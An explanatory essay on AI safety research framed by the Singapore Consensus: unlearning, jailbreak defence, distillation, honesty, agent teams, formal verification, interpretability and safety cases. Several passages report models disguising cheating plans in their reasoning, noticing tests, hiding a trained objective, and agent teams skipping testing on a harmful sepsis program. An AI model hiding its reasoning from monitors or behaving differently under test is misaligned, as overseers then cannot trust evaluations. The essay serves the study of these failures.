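If a model already has dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to suppress it through "machine unlearning", which is further training that makes the model worse at a chosen topic. According to the 2025 text, attackers could often undo protections against tampering with only dozens of fine-tuning steps. The 2026 edition reports that the best unlearning methods withstand several hundred. This may be progress, but it is far short of the 10,000 steps that O'Brien and colleagues reported for filtering.

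The likely reason is that unlearning mostly hides knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning on as few as 10 unrelated examples restored most of a model's hazardous abilities. Those examples couldn't have taught the model these abilities, so the knowledge must still have been there.

For a closed model this may be tolerable, because the company can keep other safeguards around it. Users of an open-weight model can switch those safeguards off, and its developer can't recall the copies they have downloaded. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days, but it could not have recalled every copy of gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make harmful tampering difficult enough.

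The 2026 edition has a separate heading for open-weight models and recommends that developers test them after deliberately retraining them for harm, which few do now. Open weights also help safety researchers and spread power more widely, so developers have to weigh these benefits against being unable to reverse a release.

### Hostile prompts and copied models

Adversarial training is the main defence against prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Developers search for prompts that work, train the model to resist them, and search again. The model learns to resist attacks like those it has seen, but an attacker needs only one that the developers missed. The 2026 edition cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems, but also says that developers have greatly increased the effort an attack takes. The extra effort helps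 most when a company can notice repeated attempts and close the attacker's account.

Companies also worry about customers who copy their models. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Developers commonly do this to make a smaller, cheaper version of a large model, but a rival can use it to copy a closed model's abilities, and an attacker can practise on the copy. Song and colleagues wanted services that detect unwanted distillation, and answers that make poor training material. The second is difficult because the clear explanations that customers want are also useful for training a rival's model. Song and colleagues concede that existing defences reduce performance too much at scale.

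The 2026 edition has no heading for distillation, but the dispute over it has continued. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Alibaba staff had contributed to the 2026 edition. Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, according to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). A defence against distillation helps leading companies stay ahead of their competitors, so it fits poorly in a document meant to identify results that rivals would gladly share.

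### Honesty, belief and editing

Suppose a travel assistant says a train leaves at 9.40 when it leaves at 9.14. The assistant was incompetent if it had the wrong time, and dishonest if it had the right time but gave the wrong one, perhaps to sell a ticket for a later train. A link to the timetable would fix the incompetence but might not fix the dishonesty.

The user sees the same sentence in both cases, so a tester needs some account of what the system "believes". Song and colleagues say that researchers can sometimes find internal signals of what a model assesses as true. Where they can't, honesty has no workable definition. Even a promising signal might track what people commonly say instead of what is true, and the two differ on popular falsehoods. A tester could also ask the question again when the system has no ticket to sell. A different answer would suggest dishonesty, though the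 model might just be inconsistent.

The 2026 edition says that leading models now make fewer accidental errors, but that researchers have documented distinct cases of strategic dishonesty. A single average score for "truthfulness" could improve while strategic dishonesty, the more worrying problem, got worse.

Model editing aims to correct a specific fault by changing one fact or tendency in a model, such as flattery, without broad retraining. This is difficult because facts are connected. For example, an edit that moves a company's headquarters from Paris to Rome should also change the model's answer about the nearest airport. Song and colleagues called existing tools limited. The 2026 edition no longer has a heading for model editing and mentions it only as a possible use of research into models' inner workings.

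### Leaving out autonomy, generality or intelligence

Developers can also avoid building systems that combine the three properties Song and colleagues describe: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at a task). Systems with all three are the most dangerous and the hardest to control, so the Consensus proposes research on leaving one out. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one domain but neither autonomous nor general. A robotic mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. A future self-driving car that outperformed every human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but not general.

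This scheme could plausibly protect against loss of control. An AI that can only drive a car has no obvious way to escape human oversight, though it could still kill a pedestrian. The scheme is weaker against misuse, because a person can supply the missing property. A protein model has no plans of its own, but Maiwald and colleagues warn that such models could help someone design dangerous pathogens.

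Other people can also add back a property that the developer left out. A chatbot that only answers questions becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and lets it act on its own answers. According to the 2026 edition, a model is often more likely to comply with harmful requests when used as an agent than as a chatbot. Leaving out a property therefore helps only as long as nobody adds it back later, and commercial pressure favours systems that have all three.

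In the 2025 edition, the remedy for autonomy was to train systems that lacked agency. The 2026 edition keeps the scheme but replaces that remedy with sandboxing, which lets an agent act but limits what it can affect. This is more practical for companies that already sell agents, but it moves the safeguard out of the model and towards control.

### Teams of agents

The 2026 edition gives agents and multi-agent interaction their own headings, and an experiment published that November shows why a well-behaved agent isn't enough. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided the work among eight programmers. All the agents in a team ran on the same Claude model.

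One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 cases. Even if it treated only those 27 patients, the average cost would be (27 × 4,000 + 73 × 500) / 100 = $1,445. No program could meet both goals, and the experiment measured which one the program failed to meet.

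With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for programs written by single agents. Teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice the harm or try to fix it. Across the five models in the study, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the difference. Each programmer tended to keep to its own part, which is dangerous when all eight do it, even though it is sensible for any one of them.

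Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to write a safety document for the whole system and make one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On a second task, recommending news articles, Mythos Preview's gap was only 3 points and the same behaviours explained less of it, so a developer can't predict a team's failures from one test. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's choice as the standard. That is reasonable when a missed case is fatal, but it is a judgement about what the specification should have said.

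### Incidents that existing methods could have prevented

Bengio and colleagues say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that researchers had known for years how to mitigate some of them. This is awkward in a document that asks for more research. Incidents are easier to call preventable in hindsight, but the point is strong where the methods are well established. In their guide for policymakers, they call the science on AI-generated child sexual abuse material comparatively mature and say that the main constraints are common standards, adoption and safeguards that users can't easily remove.

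The case for research is much stronger for open-weight models, since no existing safeguard withstands a determined attacker with suitable data. Research can also make precautions cheap enough to adopt, as O'Brien and colleagues did with a filter that added less than 1% to the cost of training. They also found that the leading developers who mention filtering their data don't say precisely what they removed or how well it worked. Funders could ask for those details before paying for another method. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether an incident happened because a safeguard failed or because nobody applied it properly.

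## Verification: showing that the system meets its specification

The verification section of the *Singapore Consensus* covers both testing systems by attacking them and proving mathematically that they meet their specifications. Attacks can reveal failures but can't prove that there are none. A mathematical proof can rule out failure, but only for the system and surroundings it describes. The section also covers attempts to learn why a model behaves as it does, and experiments in which researchers give a model a known flaw to see whether their methods find it.

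### Three thousand clean trials

Suppose a tester gives a chatbot 3,000 requests, drawn independently from ordinary use, and it handles every one properly. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate.

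A failure rate of 0.1% would still allow 10,000 failures in 10 million uses. To lower the bound to one failure in 10 million uses, the tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, and concludes that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That is a little generous, since a car that averaged one failure per million miles would still have a 37% chance of driving a million miles without one. More importantly, the paper points out that even a correct bound depends on conditions staying the same. If other drivers get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, the old record no longer predicts the failure rate.

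The bound doesn't apply to attackers either, because they choose their requests. A phrase that unlocks dangerous advice may be so unusual that 30 million ordinary requests never contain it, yet anyone who finds it can use it repeatedly. Red teams search for such inputs, and may work through prompts alone, through the interface a company offers to programmers, or by altering the model's parameters. They find many real faults but miss others, so the system may be capable of worse behaviour than any they find. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, according to Dalrymple and colleagues, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release.

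Some failures appear only when several systems interact. Song and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is safe among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which don't behave like humans. Such failures are hard to produce in a laboratory, so the Consensus also recommends theory, simulation and field tests.

Language models can sometimes tell when they are being tested. The 2026 edition reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for AI companies, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A model that recognises a test may behave the same way outside it, but testers can no longer assume that it does. More trials don't help, because even three million clean answers from such a model may be no evidence of how it behaves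 elsewhere. The 2026 edition recommends removing cues that reveal a test and watching for suspicious behaviour during testing.

### A proof for every date

Formal verification uses a proof instead of a sample of test cases. For the weekday program from the specification stage, the developer could require that 1 January 2000 is a Saturday and that each date falls one weekday after the date before it. A proof that the program meets both requirements covers every date, including those nobody tried, but no such proof exists for the program that only memorised ten dates.

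The proof can still mislead her. If she types "Sunday" instead of "Saturday" in the specification, a program that gets every date wrong can pass. And if a historian asks about an English date in 1700, even the correct program gives the wrong weekday, because England still used the Julian calendar. The reasoning is sound in both cases, but the first has a wrong specification and the second has wrong assumptions about the world.

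Dalrymple and colleagues, who include three planners of the Consensus (Bengio, Russell and Tegmark), build their proposal for "guaranteed safe AI" from the same elements. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a *verifier* then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a reliable limit on the probability that it doesn't.

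One of their examples is translating a program from C into Rust. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain security flaws. The world model covers the inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A language model writes the translation, and nobody needs to understand how it does so, because the proof is about the finished code.

They also offer a simple way to allow for an imperfect world model. If the model is wrong at each step with probability at most ε, a guarantee covering n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, that bound is about 90% over 100 steps but 37% over 1,000. An agent that works for days therefore needs a much more accurate world model than a chatbot that answers one question.

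Current methods cannot prove anything this strong about a large neural network, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. One workaround is program synthesis, which turns part of what a network has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check. This works only for some skills, since a physicist can write a program to steer a rocket but not one that reproduces how she recognises her mother's face.

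Engineers can also build a system from small verified parts. These must include the hardware, since attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of the chips. Some parts can't be specified, however. For example, nobody can define "pedestrian" precisely enough to prove that a camera system always detects one. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the safety of the whole car instead, with monitors that check whether the world model's assumptions hold on the road and switch to a backup if they don't.

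### What a proof leaves out

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while the most serious dangers from AI lie in the physical world. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Their guarantee covered bugs in the code, but not the landing itself or even a defective transistor in the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

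The gap is wider in biology. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence could never harm anyone would require simulating its effects on a whole human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one unusually simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter on Dickson's article replies that the actual proposal is only for a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is much more feasible, but the guarantee would not cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had thought to list.

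Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They add that an AI able to carry out elaborate plans reliably would need a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. That argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that people could read and check such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that accuracy and readability may conflict when the model includes human behaviour. They propose proving safety for a whole range of things a person might do, without predicting which, but fewer useful systems will pass as that range widens.

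A more modest reply is to begin with what people can specify. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a participant who is evidently Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author on provably safe systems, argues that engineers can design software to be easy to verify, starting with critical infrastructure and the hardware that AI runs on, so they don't need to verify arbitrary software. The Consensus similarly mentions AI-written code and containment. A proof could show that nothing an agent runs inside its sandbox can open a network connection, whatever the agent is trying to do.

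Another participant in that discussion points out a limit of this reply. A proof can establish that a program never drives two motors in opposite directions, but not that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, because nobody can write down all the bugs. Proofs are therefore better at protecting software from the world than at protecting the world from software. Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likewise supports using AI to build verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety.

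### Cheaper proofs

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding this line of research since mid-2024. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first, was set up to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees and to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple then dropped a plan to fund specialised AI for the purpose because general models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. Ammann, who now directs the programme, reports in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA moved the £18 million involved into tools for writing and checking proofs. Ammann also considers early international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely.

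The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is concentrating first on cybersecurity, where the method has a good record. An earlier American military programme used a formally verified operating-system kernel, seL4, in real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. The verified components withstood sustained attacks by red teams. The main obstacle has been the effort required to produce proofs for larger systems, and AI is now removing that obstacle.

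In October 2026 OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of outside experts accepted it the following month, as Kagan-Kans reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026). People can use an AI's proof without trusting the AI, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can do the checking. It is also harder to get a faulty program past a proof checker than past a set of tests, because the AI must show that the program works in every case.

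Mathematicians had set out precisely what a proof about Yang–Mills theory must show long before an AI found one, but no one has stated "this chatbot never gives harmful advice" precisely enough for an AI to prove it. Ammann writes that as proofs become more numerous, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people must still examine. AI can help by proposing specifications or finding cases in which two candidate specifications differ. Someone must then decide which specification is right, which is the task of validation.

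The 2025 Consensus discussed guarantees under both design and verification. The 2026 edition covers them in one subsection on quantitative verification and says current methods are neither common nor practical for frontier systems.

### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model represents concepts and computes its answers internally. If researchers could identify the activity that corresponds to deception, they might catch a model that behaved well only during tests. They could also check whether unlearning had removed dangerous knowledge or merely hidden it. Song and colleagues wrote that such techniques "uniquely" let researchers assess what happens inside a model, and hoped that thorough techniques could support a case for its safety. They were less hopeful about explainability tools, which attribute an answer to particular features of the input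 and are often unreliable.

By 2026 some developers were using interpretability to supplement their alignment tests and to monitor models in use. The 2026 edition, however, questions how much "unique, practical value" it offers. A method that requires access to a model's internals and months of expert work should find faults that careful questioning would miss, but researchers have not yet shown that interpretability generally does. The edition adds a psychological approach, which studies a model through its behaviour in experiments, but says this will probably not provide very strong assurance.

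In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) has since announced that Anthropic's interpretability team is moving away from trying to explain neural networks fully and towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but was making better progress at translating its internal activity into text. Anthropic already bases monitors on such translations, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A readable translation is easy to believe, so researchers need ways to tell when it is wrong.

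### Reading the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, or "chain of thought", before answering. Reading it is much easier than interpreting billions of parameters, but the text may leave out what determined the answer.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Some omissions may be harmless, since people also leave things out when they explain a choice. But a reader who relied on the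 written reasoning would usually have been wrong about why the answer changed.

Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google describes a run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the shortcuts it admitted would have made the model seem much improved. OpenAI had earlier encountered the same problem when a penalty taught a model to disguise its plans to cheat. Google cites its accident as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

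If a model writes that it will cheat, the developer therefore has good reason to investigate, but written reasoning that shows no such plan is only weak evidence that the model won't cheat. The 2026 edition moves the monitoring of written reasoning from verification to control, where it fits better because a monitor that catches some bad plans is useful even if it misses others.

### Planting a flaw

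When an inspection finds nothing, the model may be sound or the inspectors may have missed something. "Model organisms" help researchers tell which is true. The name comes from medicine, where researchers give mice a disease to test a treatment. AI researchers deliberately train a flaw into a model, such as harmful behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, and then check whether a safety method detects it.

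Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to do whatever it believed the automated raters used in training would favour, even where users wouldn't want it, and to hide this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. Three found it, using methods that included examining the model's internal features, probing its behaviour and searching its training data. The team that failed could only query the model, without access to its parameters or training data.

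Four teams and one model are too few to give a detection rate. A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arises by accident. A fair trial should include sound models as well, to measure how often inspectors raise false alarms. Still, the result supports Song and colleagues' warning that limited access often weakens verification, and the team that failed had about as much access as an outside auditor usually has.

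Song and colleagues also suggest that outsiders could build model organisms, which are models with deliberately planted flaws, to check the methods companies use internally. They cite a survey that found too little research of this kind, but the 2026 edition of the Consensus no longer has a subsection on model organisms.

### Combining the evidence

A safety case brings such evidence together in a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot won't give useful help with bioweapons. It might argue that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, citing its filtering of the training data and failed attempts to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning. It might add that a separate filter blocks dangerous requests, citing red-team results. Reviewers can then challenge the assumptions behind each claim. For example, the fine-tuning tests may have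 used the wrong texts, or the red team may have lacked expertise in biology.

Combining safeguards can greatly strengthen a safety case, but only if they fail independently. If two filters each miss one attack in 1,000 and their failures are unrelated, both will miss about one attack in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this calculation as part of ordinary safety engineering. But if the same disguised wording gets past both filters, both may miss almost one attack in 1,000. Testing the pair directly would require about three million trials without a miss to support a one-in-a-million claim, and the result would apply only to attacks like those tested.

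According to the 2026 edition, established evaluation methods can't give high-confidence estimates of a model's worst-case risks. For now, developers can more easily make a convincing case for a narrow claim, such as that an agent can't escape its sandbox, than for the claim that a general-purpose model will never cause serious harm.
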